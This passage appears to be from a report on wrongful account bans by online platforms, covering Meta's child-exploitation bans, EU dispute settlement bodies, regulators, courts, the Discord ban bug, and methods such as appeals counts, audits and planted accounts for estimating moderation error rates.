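*Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports an experiment in a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. Randomly chosen discussions carried an announcement of the forum's rules, and the others did not. In discussions with the announcement, newcomers' compliance with the rules was more than eight percentage points higher and their participation was 70% higher on average. The announcement probably caused these differences, since the discussions were chosen at random. But people saw it before they had done anything wrong, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for explaining a penalty afterwards.

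*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so moderators may have tended to write explanations to people who were already likely to improve. If the result holds, detailed reasons need not cost companies much, because software can write them.

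In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran an online experiment comparing several ways of appealing an automated moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decision as fairer, see the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, to automation and to the system's inconsistency.

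Adding an appeal form may not win a company its users' trust. This is a weak argument against appeals, since their main purpose is to find mistakes, but it suggests judging an appeal system by the errors it corrects rather than by user ratings.

### Meta's bans over child sexual exploitation

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation and closed their accounts. More than 100 contacted the BBC, according to a BBC report republished by the radio station RTC 89FM, and by August the number had passed 500. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) describes similar complaints that viewers in Los Angeles sent to a local television station.

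David, from Aberdeen, whose name the BBC changed, lost access to Instagram on 4 June and appealed the same day. Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*, a BBC story reposted by Muffett (2025).

BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several more cases, including that of Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas who did not know which post had caused her suspension. She guessed it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Her appeal seems to have achieved nothing, but Meta restored the account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office.

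Ryan, a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Meta banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him, this time on Facebook too. His Facebook account came back two days later, but his Instagram account stayed closed.

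Ryan's case is the strongest evidence of these, because Instagram admitted the mistake in writing. It also shows that a human reviewer isn't enough, since one had upheld the ban. It isn't known what the reviewer saw, or whether that included Ryan's explanation. Lucia's case is weaker evidence, because a company may restore an account to avoid bad publicity even when it is unsure about the facts.

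Meta also banned users for reasons other than child abuse. Yassmine Boussihmed spent five years building an Instagram following for her dress shop in Eindhoven, then lost it in April 2025 under Meta's "account integrity" policy. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage-four lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days because of a supposed cybersecurity violation.

The Oversight Board received similar complaints in early 2026 among the more than 750 comments on its case. Many people described appeals that Meta had rejected within moments. One commenter said that Meta had reinstated the same Instagram account several times after finding no violation, then closed it again and called the decision final. When he asked for the evidence, he received template replies until Meta stopped him from writing back.

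Another commenter successfully appealed after Meta flagged an old Facebook post as child sexual exploitation. Meta accepted that this was wrong and restored the post and the Facebook account, but the linked Instagram account stayed closed. The commenter paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff. The staff said they could not start a review and that the commenter had to appeal, but the app offered no way to do so.

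The Board calls these complaints anecdotal, and nobody has checked them against Meta's records. But they suggest specific faults Meta could look for, such as linked accounts that stay closed after a successful appeal. The complaint about having to pay to reach a person also raises a legal question in the EU, where Article 12 of the DSA requires companies to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely only on automated tools.

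Meta has said little in reply. In June 2025 it acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but it denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It repeatedly declined to discuss individual cases with the BBC, but often lifted the bans the BBC asked about. In July it said it was taking "aggressive action" against accounts that broke its rules, including removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Since then the European Commission has brought a case over Meta's appeal system, and Meta has begun using AI to handle appeals.

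### Why complaints do not give an error rate

The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports, presents thousands of wrongful suspensions as fact. The news reports show only that thousands of people complained.

The complaints don't establish an error rate because they give neither the number of wrong bans nor the total number of bans. As with the complaints about Google, some people who complain are guilty, and many innocent people don't complain. Some of the 36,000 people who signed a petition against Meta's bans may never have lost an account.

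The total number of accounts removed is just as uncertain. Besides the 635,000 figure, Meta has said it removed 4 million accounts in a year, according to The Wire's *Meta says it removed 160000 advertiser accounts in India*. Dividing the BBC's 500 complainants by 4 million gives about 0.01%, while dividing the petition's 36,000 signatures by 635,000 gives nearly 6%. Neither percentage is a real estimate, and the second is more than 400 times the first.

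Meta's denial and the users' complaints could both be reasonable. If 1% of 4 million closures were wrong, Meta could say that 99% were right, but 40,000 people would still have lost their accounts unfairly.

### Fraudsters appeal too

The main argument against generous appeals is that dishonest ones take up time reviewers could spend on innocent users. People who sell fake accounts or run scams have good reason to appeal, and they can write thousands of appeals with software.

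The cost of carefully reviewing ordinary appeals looks manageable. Meta reported about 76,900 appeals and 1,800 restored items on its EU messaging services in 2024, or one restoration for every 43 appeals. If a careful review took ten minutes and cost €5, reviewing every appeal would take about 12,800 hours, or seven or eight people working full time for a year, and each corrected mistake would cost about €210. That is a lot to spend on one deleted comment but very little for an account that holds someone's business or ten years of messages. The cost per correction would fall if the reviewers found mistakes that Meta's present system misses.

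Fake accounts could add greatly to the work of reviewing appeals. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, most of them presumably fake. If the owners of 1% of a billion accounts appealed and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 full-time reviewers. Fraudsters who automated their appeals could make the workload much larger.

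The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits the rights to reasons and appeal in two cases. A company need not give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content". After a warning, a platform must also stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. It must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the total, the seriousness of the misuse and, if possible, the person's intent. A parent who appeals three times about the same photo should not count as abusing the system, particularly if each appeal adds evidence.

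The exception for spam is riskier, because software can also mistake an honest user for a spammer. Boussihmed's shop had five years of posts and more than 5,000 followers, unlike a new fake account. A company could use such signs to decide which appeals its human reviewers read first, so that they spend most of their time on people who have a lot to lose.

Detailed reasons can also help fraudsters avoid detection. When a company closes an account over a forbidden picture, it can identify the picture and the rule without revealing how the software found it. This is harder with fake accounts, where the evidence may be a pattern such as hundreds of sign-ups from one device. There the company could keep the pattern secret and let users prove who they are.

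AI has made it easy to forge a convincing doctor's letter. A reviewer who doubts a letter could ask the user for permission to call the clinic, using a number from a public directory rather than the one on the letter. For Mark and Cassio, that call could have confirmed the innocent explanation in a few minutes.

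## Review by someone outside the company

If the company won't call the clinic, or ignores what the clinic tells it, the user needs someone outside the company to review the case. The user can take it to a dispute settlement body certified under EU law, a review board that the company set up, a regulator or a court.

| Route | Who can use it | What the reviewer sees | Must the company obey? | Cost to the user | Time |
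|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU settlement body | Users of online platforms in the EU | What the company sends, and the user's statement | No | Free at present | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe |
| Oversight Board | Users, about posts; only Meta, about accounts | Meta's file and public comments | Yes, in the case itself | Free | Four and a half months in its first account case |
| EU regulator | Anyone the company's conduct affects | Whatever it orders the company to produce | Yes, but the order may not reopen an account | Free | Months or years |
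| Indian appellate committee | Users in India | Written submissions from both sides | Yes | No lawyer needed | Target of 30 days |
| Court | Anyone who can afford to sue | Evidence from both sides | Yes | Often thousands of euros or dollars | Days for an urgent order, years for a final judgment |

### Settlement bodies in the EU

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute with an online platform to any certified settlement body they choose. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies. All were free for users, and the platform pays the fees whichever side wins.

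Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, reviews disputes between users and Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Google Maps, and has published detailed figures on its work. A user explains the case on a form, and the Centre asks the platform for the material in dispute. For a closed account, it asks for the last item that led to the closure. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default ruling for the user without deciding who was right.

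The table combines figures from two Appeals Centre Europe reports, *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* and *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The two periods overlap by five months.

| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 9,822 | More than 24,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 3,337 | About 12,400 |
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
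| Default rulings for the user | 52% | 72% |
| Platform reversed after review | 25% | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Reversal rate where reviewers saw the material | About 52% | 59% |

Users won 77% of the decisions in the earlier period and 88% in the later one, counting default rulings as wins. Those figures mostly measure how often platforms sent nothing. The reversal rate in the last row better shows how often the reviewers disagreed with the platform, but it mixes different kinds of dispute. In the later period, the reviewers reversed 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up, 52% of decisions to remove a post and only 35% of decisions to suspend an account.

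Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the newest overall rate as 74%, for the year to September 2026, when the Centre received 43,000 disputes. The increase probably has little to do with banned users, because from April 2026 the Centre received more eligible disputes about fraud and scams than about any other subject. It found that platforms had left up suspected scams that broke the rules in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

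### Winning because the company sent nothing

People who had lost an account sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests between June 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the reviewers saw the relevant material in fewer than 150 cases. They found that the ban was wrong in 35% of those, or about 50 of the 14,000 requests.

Meta was responsible for most of the missing evidence. It sent the Centre material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the item, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Some argued that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeated violations, an argument the Centre rejects.

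The 35% rate is therefore hard to interpret. Bans may be more accurate than removals of single posts, because a company often bans a user only after several violations. But a company that sends 2% of its files may send those it finds easiest to defend. The Centre had reviewed only 56 Facebook bans and reversed 25 of them. When a user is banned over five strikes, asking only for the last item can also let a mistake in the other four go unnoticed.

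Some of the claims that material had disappeared may be true. Meta also told the Düsseldorf court that the film association's posts had disappeared. But missing material is a poor excuse for withholding evidence, because a company that can't say what a user posted has no good basis for keeping the account closed.

A default ruling rarely solves the user's problem. The Centre tells the user they have won, but the company that ignored the request can also ignore the ruling. The Centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week. Lawmakers could give default rulings more force by requiring a platform to reopen the account, perhaps with limited features, until it produces the evidence. They would need exceptions for suspected grooming and for accounts just created in bulk by a program, since a fraudster could otherwise win back thousands of accounts whenever a platform missed a deadline.

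### YouTube's privacy objection

YouTube sent the Centre no material before September 2025. The Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). It decided 16 of them by opening links that users supplied, which works only for material still online.

A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025) that the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data. YouTube said it would not share any without an agreement that complied with the GDPR.

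The privacy objection to outside review has some force, because a disputed video may show people who never agreed to a review, and an account's history can include private information about others. The objection is weakest when users request a review of their own public videos, since they want the reviewer to see them. In any case, a written agreement on access, storage and deletion should be enough to address it.

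YouTube and the Centre later signed such an agreement, and the Centre received its first items before its May 2026 report. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the Centre asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received only two. Some of these requests may have come before the agreement, but the lack of one can no longer explain most of the refusals.

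### Why platforms can ignore the rulings

Sullivan and colleagues trace the weakness of these rulings to the drafting of the DSA. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement in a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Platforms made more accurate decisions when users could go to an outside body. In the game, rulings bound the platform, and users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The European Commission used that fee model in its first draft of the law. The final version made the fee optional. It also made the rulings non-binding, because critics feared that private bodies would replace the courts.

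Review bodies that charge users a fee lose them to those that don't, so fees have disappeared. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary's regulator cut a fee of about €10 to zero in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who draw on their work with an industry group of platforms, argue that the system now rewards bodies for handling many cases rather than for improving platforms' decisions.

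A body that earns money from each case and competes for users has a reason to rule in their favour. The figures for accounts show little sign of this, since the Centre upheld about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine. Its funding could also raise the suspicion that it favours platforms, because it began with a grant from the trust that Meta set up to finance the Oversight Board.

The cost to platforms looks small. The Centre planned to charge them €95 a case at its launch, according to NTD's *European Body Set Up to Resolve Disputes With TikTok, YouTube, and Facebook*. At that price, its 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 would have cost the platforms just under €1 million in total.

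Platforms sometimes follow the rulings. By August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the reversals it responded to, or around 100, and TikTok 10 out of 20. One Romanian user lost a TikTok account over a video that supposedly contained hate speech. The Centre found that the video did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reopened the account. But the Centre still doesn't receive consistent information about what happens after its rulings, so nobody can calculate how often platforms restore an account because of one.

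Some dispute bodies decide faster than others. For *Rights without reach*, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, took 50 disputes to four of them. After 90 days, the DSA's normal limit, half had no decision. User Rights, a German body, got 73% of the disputed posts removed, while the Maltese body ADROIT had decided none of its eleven cases. HateAid was asking platforms to delete illegal posts, so its results may not apply to closed accounts.

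Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute in the year to March 2026. An earlier average of 19 days, for disputes it received in August 2025, is misleading because it seems to include only those decided by the end of that month, which leaves out all the slow ones.

Many banned users can't use the Centre. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *FAQs*, it doesn't review bans for using a fake account, evading an earlier ban or being under the minimum age. It also excludes hacked accounts, copyright cases, and accounts that a platform closed over suspected CSAM or only because of a link to another suspended account. The last exclusion affects people who lose an Instagram account because of a mistake on Facebook.

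### The Oversight Board

Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. This makes the Board's rulings stronger than those of the settlement bodies. But its charter lets users appeal only decisions about content, so the Board can review an account closure only if Meta refers it.

The Board announced a new referral on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had closed an Instagram account in February because its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and its name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing. Two users had reported it, and a human reviewer had confirmed the violation. Meta asked the Board how far a company can infer a user's intentions from a name or a picture.

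As in the Board's first account case, the Board has Meta's reasons but no appeal from the account holder. Companies can learn useful rules from such cases, but the Board can't discover Meta's mistakes if Meta decides which closures the Board sees. Meta is unlikely to refer the case of someone it has wrongly accused and then ignored.

The Oversight Board says it took 135 days to decide its first account case after selecting it. The Board hears very few cases and aims mainly to change Meta's rules. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of its recommendations, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. To let users appeal about accounts, the Board would need a much larger staff or a way to sample the closures that users dispute. A random sample would be better than referrals from Meta because it would include cases that embarrass the company.

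### Regulators

A regulator can force a company to produce documents and can fine it, but it usually investigates the company's overall system rather than one person's ban. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta's appeal system on Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Services Act. The system did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach evidence, which made it hard for them to show why a decision was wrong.

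After these findings, Meta could inspect the Commission's file and reply. It denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its appeals process. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but a fine would not reopen anyone's account. The Commission's criticism fits what banned users had described, and Meta could cheaply add a free-text box with room for a doctor's letter.

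In November 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reported that platforms, settlement bodies, national regulators and the European Commission were still discussing best practices for sharing evidence and carrying out rulings.

Individuals can complain to their national regulator under Article 53 of the DSA. HateAid made seven complaints, mostly to the German regulator, which had 24 employees for this work. In several cases, HateAid waited six or seven months to learn that the regulator had passed the complaint on to Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters. The Irish regulator told HateAid that one complaint about Meta had become part of the Commission's proceedings. That may have helped the Commission's case, but the process is too slow for someone trying to get back into an account.

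A data protection authority may be more useful to someone who lost private files, because the GDPR covers email and cloud storage as well as social networks. It can order a company to correct false data or to stop making unlawful automated decisions. The process can be slow. The Dutch fine on Uber came about four years after the last incident it covered.

India has a quicker procedure for individual complaints. Since March 2023, users unhappy with the answer of a company's grievance officer have been able to appeal online to one of three Grievance Appellate Committees, each made up of a chairperson and two other members. The user has 30 days to appeal, and the committee should try to decide within another 30. Companies must carry out its orders.

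The European settlement bodies lack that combination of a short deadline and a binding order. The drawback is that the Indian government appoints the committees, which could let it favour its supporters in disputes over political posts. Critics of the government may not trust a committee to restore their accounts. The risk is smaller in disputes about family photos, but the same members hear both kinds of case.

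### Courts in the United States

A banned user's most obvious argument in an American court is that the company denied them due process. This argument fails under the state-action rule, which says that the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process restrict only governments and those acting for them. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a private organisation running public-access television channels did not count as the government. The majority reasoned that hosting other people's speech is not something that only governments have traditionally done. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to YouTube and rejected the plaintiff's argument that the site had become a public forum.

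A company can become a state actor if the government forces it to do something or acts jointly with it. The duty to report CSAM, which a parent might cite, doesn't include closing the account, so closing it remains the company's own decision.

The next obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One part bars treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. Courts have usually regarded removing a user's posts or account as a publisher's decision, so the user can't sue over it. Another part protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent or "otherwise objectionable".

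Users have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over broken promises. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer whom Twitter permanently banned, argued that the company had broken its contract with her. A California appeals court held in 2021 that Section 230 barred the claim, because she was really objecting to Twitter's decision about what to publish. The Ninth Circuit was more open to contract claims in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements. It held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from a claim that it had broken its promise to act against scams.

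Under the reasoning in *Calise*, a user might have a claim if a company promised a human review and never carried one out. The claim would be narrow because terms of service usually reserve wide discretion to close accounts, and companies word their statements to avoid firm promises. Meta's terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. A court could therefore find that a company broke its promise and still award less than the cost of filing the case.

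A parent may do better by suing over a false statement in a police report, as William Lawshe did, than by suing over the account closure. That claim requires a false statement, and Google's reviewers apparently did look at Mark's photos before the company reported him.

### Courts in Europe

European courts have been more willing to restore accounts, because they read a platform's contract with its users in light of consumer law and fundamental rights. Some have acted very quickly. In May 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to reopen the page of Der III. Weg, a small far-right party, until the European Parliament election a few days later. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful, but found that wrongly keeping the party offline during a campaign would harm it much more than wrongly having to host the page would harm Facebook.

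That comparison would also suit a wrongly closed email account, because the user's losses grow each day. The user would find it harder to win in a child-abuse case, because a mistaken order could let an offender contact children again. A judge could avoid most of that risk by ordering the company only to let the user read mail and to delete nothing.

Final judgments take far longer. Facebook and Instagram removed pages, groups and an account belonging to SIN, a Polish charity that advises drug users on reducing harm. SIN sued in 2019, and in March 2024 a Warsaw court ordered Meta to restore them. The Düsseldorf film association waited more than two years for its judgment, but Meta restored its page about three months after the association sued. A lawsuit can therefore get a page restored before the judge rules, but only for people who can pay a lawyer and accept the risk of losing.

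Campaign groups can spread that cost over many users. *SOCIAL MEDIA* (2026) is a CIVICUS Lens interview from September 2026 with Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored about legal action against Meta in the Netherlands. Repro Uncensored has documented thousands of cases of online censorship in more than 50 countries and helped to restore dozens of accounts. So even with organised support, only a small share of the people affected get their accounts back.

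### Which route would help the parent

None of these routes would have helped Mark much. He lived in California, where no settlement body or regulator reviews such bans, and the Oversight Board deals only with Meta. A lawsuit would have faced the obstacles above, and he had decided against one because of the cost.

A parent in the EU would have more options, but could not use the out-of-court dispute settlement bodies certified under Article 21 of the DSA. Like the DSA's right to an internal appeal, Article 21 covers online platforms but not a phone's private backup. Even if the parent had instead lost an Instagram account over suspected abuse material, Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, would refuse the case.

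The refusal depends on the company's label. Appeals Centre Europe does accept disputes about "child sexualisation", and child exploitation and abuse made up 29% of the eligible disputes from Ireland in its latest report. So a user accused of posting a sexualised comment about a child can get an outside review, but one accused of sharing an abuse image can't, even if the user's complaint is that the company mislabelled the image.

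The Centre has considered medical context in a case about an adult. Facebook removed a Polish user's picture of a man checking himself for testicular cancer because it contained nudity. The Centre found that Meta's exception for medical self-examination applied and recommended restoring the picture with a warning screen. A reviewer could also consider medical context when a picture shows a child's infection.

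Outside review is difficult because outsiders are generally not allowed to possess or view CSAM, and a review body can't tell whether a picture is a lawful medical photo without looking at it. A company could also break the law by sending out a file it believed to be CSAM. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish-based body that opened in September 2026, reviews account suspensions on illegal-content grounds, which may include these bans. It would have the same problem with the image.

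For now, the EU parent's best option is to go to court. A court can rely on police and prosecutors, who may lawfully examine the photo, and can order the company to restore the account. The parent should first ask for an urgent order that stops the company from deleting anything, since winning after two years would help little if the photos and emails were gone. The parent can also complain to a data protection authority for free, and can do so during the lawsuit if national rules allow it.

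Settlement bodies could take these cases without receiving the image. Someone with legal permission to view it, such as the police or a child-protection hotline, could say what it shows. The settlement body would then examine what the company told the user, whether a new reviewer considered the explanation, and whether the medical records match the date of the photo. It could order a fresh review or the return of the other data even if doubt remained about what the image showed. In Mark's case, it would have had the clinic's messages, a report in which the police found no crime, and two refusals from Google.

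## Counting wrongful penalties after the fact

A settlement body or a court can correct one user's case, but that doesn't show how many other people the company has wrongly penalised. Companies often publish their overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions they reversed. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all penalties that were wrong.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

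Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts in a year. The owners of 20,000 appeal, and the company reverses 6,000 of those bans, so the overturn rate is 30%. The company has thereby admitted that at least 6,000 of the 100,000 bans, or 6%, were wrong.

These figures don't show how many of the 80,000 people who did not appeal were innocent. The error rate is 6% if all of them broke the rules and 86%, or 86,000 people, if none did. Both figures assume the company was right to refuse the other 14,000 appeals, and would be higher if it wrongly refused some of them.

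Applying the 30% rate to everyone assumes that people who appeal are as likely to be innocent as people who don't. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, which would make 30% too high. But, as with the complaints about Meta, many innocent people stay silent and some guilty people appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds that families differ in their ability to appeal a predicted exam grade, and that richer ones are likely to appeal more often.

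The answer depends on how many wrongly banned people appeal and win, which the company doesn't know:

| Share of wrongly banned people who appeal and win | Wrong bans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 6,700 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 12,000 | 12% |
| 20% | 30,000 | 30% |
| 10% | 60,000 | 60% |

The overturn rate can also change when the error rate does not. If the company made its appeal form so tedious that only 8,000 people finished it, and 4,000 of them won, the overturn rate would rise to 50% with no more wrong bans than before.

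### Using appeals as a minimum

The number of penalties reversed on appeal can still serve as a minimum count of wrongful penalties. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper with no empirical results, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta work out when this is valid. Estimating the total reliably from appeals requires that the people who appeal resemble everyone else, but a minimum doesn't. If few people appeal, the minimum is far below the true number but still correct.

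Their check compares the minimum with a target the company has set in advance. Let D be the number of decisions, R the number the company reversed on appeal, and b the largest share of wrong decisions the company has said it will accept. Let ε be the share of reversals that did not really correct a mistake, for example because the company restored something out of goodwill. The company has missed its target if

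(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

In the paper's illustration, a company aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. It removes one million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. To dispute that it missed its target, the company would have to argue that more than 36.2% of the reversals did not correct real mistakes. The company could also see the problem before every appeal finished, because 30,000 reversals are enough to reach the 3% limit.

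The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the D decisions, and the company counts it only once.
- The reviewer on appeal used the same evidence, rules and standard of proof as the original reviewer.
- Apart from the share ε, a reversal means that the original decision was wrong under the company's own rules.
- The company set the target before it knew the results, and meant it to apply to these particular decisions.
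- If the company also uses an audit, it chose the sample without regard to who had appealed, and the audit's margin of error is reliable.

According to the paper, the most likely cause of a false alarm is comparing reversals with the wrong set of decisions. Suppose a company bans 100,000 people in January and 10,000 in February, and most appeals against the January bans succeed in February. Dividing February's reversals by February's bans could give an error rate of 60% when the real minimum was about 6%.

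The rule about evidence is a bigger problem for closed accounts. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals based on new evidence, treating them as new decisions. That makes sense for measuring whether reviewers applied the rules correctly to what they saw. But if Google had reopened Mark's account because of the police report, the reversal would not have counted, even though he was innocent all along. A company could publish separate counts of both kinds of reversal. Reversals on the original evidence would show how often its reviewers misjudged a case, and reversals on new evidence would show how often it could have avoided a mistake by asking the user first.

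The check can show that a company missed its target, but not that it met it. It also gives the company a reason to refuse appeals. If the company in the first example had turned down half of the 6,000 people who won, the minimum would have fallen from 6% to 3%, even though the company had wrongly banned just as many people. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want a company to explain any fall in reversals before anyone treats it as an improvement.

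A company could also meet a target for wrongful removals by missing more abuse. The same method gives a minimum number of misses by counting the items the company removed only after a user reported them. If a company removes a million items on its own and another 140,000 only after user reports, it found at most about 88% of the forbidden material itself.

### Random audits and planted accounts

To learn about the 80,000 people who never appealed, the company has to review some of their cases. If new reviewers examine 1,000 of the 100,000 bans, chosen at random, and find that 80 were wrong, the error rate is probably between 6% and 10%, a far narrower range than 6% to 86%. At an hour per case, including time to ask the user for an explanation, the audit would take one reviewer a little over half a year.

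A sample of that size can still overlook a small group. If 500 of the 100,000 bans involved medical photos, the audit would include about five of them. The company should sample such groups separately, starting with bans that rest on one classifier flag.

Auditors who learned the same rules from the same trainers as the original reviewers will tend to misread the same pictures, so the audit will understate the error rate. Outside auditors would help, but in child-abuse cases they would usually have to work without the images, as the settlement bodies do.

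Agarwal and colleagues show that simply comparing an audit with the appeal figures can't reveal whether moderation has got worse. The comparison raises an alarm when reversals exceed the highest number of errors the audit allows for. If the company starts making twice as many mistakes, a sound audit finds twice as many, so the limit rises and there is no alarm. An alarm means that the audit or the records are faulty. To detect worsening moderation, the company needs a target that doesn't change with the audit.

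A company can also test its system with planted accounts. It fills them with material it knows to be innocent, such as medical pictures whose owners have agreed to the test, and tracks what happens to them. Any penalty is a mistake. If the system flags 100 of 2,000 innocent medical pictures, its false-positive rate for that kind of picture is about 5%. The test can also cover the human review, the notice and the appeal. The company would have to intercept the case before anyone sent a CyberTip, because a false report would waste police time.

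| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | A minimum number of wrong penalties | People who did not appeal, or whose appeals wrongly failed |
| Random audit | An estimate for all penalties | Mistakes that the auditors share with the first reviewers |
| Planted accounts | How each step treats material known to be innocent | Innocent material that nobody thought to plant, and how common it is |

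### About 8,400 wrongful bans at Discord

From May to early July 2026, the chat service Discord banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images, including chessboards, spreadsheets and game screenshots, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Few testers would have thought to test the system with a picture of a chessboard.

According to Discord's statements in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material, and pictures that merely look similar can produce a false match. Discord said the software should have paused users' uploads while an employee checked the picture, but a bug caused it to ban their accounts instead. Employees then reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans automatically.

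Human review worked as intended in these cases, but the users stayed banned. Discord counted about 8,200 such accounts before the first weekend of July and 200 more during it. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the earlier group at about 8,000.

Users seem to have found the pattern before Discord did. The controversy started when one of them posted that Discord was banning people for pictures of square grids, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that the fault got Discord's attention after the 200 weekend bans. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for CSAM over a Minecraft screenshot. Discord's full explanation, which a forum user, donn, reposted in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, covers the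 cause and the repair but not how the company discovered the fault.

The 8,200 bans in the five to nine weeks before the weekend come to between 130 and 230 a day, compared with about 100 a day that weekend. The weekend probably stood out because its victims had all posted grids and could discover this by comparing notes. The earlier bans were for other harmless images, and each of those users may have thought the mistake was a one-off.

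Discord admitted that it "should have caught this sooner", said it had unbanned everyone affected, and promised better safeguards. In a note attached to Discord's post, X users disputed that everyone got their account back.

Discord probably had the evidence from the start, since its records should have listed each of these accounts as both cleared and banned. A daily search for accounts with both labels would have exposed the fault within days. A small random audit would also have had a good chance of finding it. If the faulty bans made up 5% of all closures, checking 50 closed accounts a week would have had about a 92% chance of catching at least one in the first week.

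Windows Central calls 8,000 bans a very small number for a service with more than 200 million monthly users. That comparison helps show how likely an ordinary user was to be banned by mistake. Judging how far to trust a ban would require the total number of accounts Discord closed after such matches, which Discord's explanation leaves out.

### What the EU's public data can show

Under the DSA, platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public Transparency Database. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The data can show how many penalties a platform imposed, when, on what grounds, and whether it reported that software was involved. A sudden jump in one category could lead a regulator to ask about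 a fault like Discord's.

But the statements describe each decision without including the content, and nobody can match them to a particular post or user, so outsiders can't check whether any decision was right. Earlier studies also found that the database had no explicit fields for some penalties, including actions on accounts. A wrongful ban may be harder to find there than the removal of a single post.

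All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their own reports, but the matching database entries contradicted this. A user checking whether a person looked at their case could find conflicting information in the two sources.

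The platforms must now state in their periodic reports how accurate their automated removals are and how they calculated the figure. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. A company could count every decision it has not reversed as correct. The company in the invented example would then report an accuracy of 94%, and could raise it to 100% by refusing every appeal. The rules also don't require companies to set a target in advance, so reversals can't show that a company missed one.

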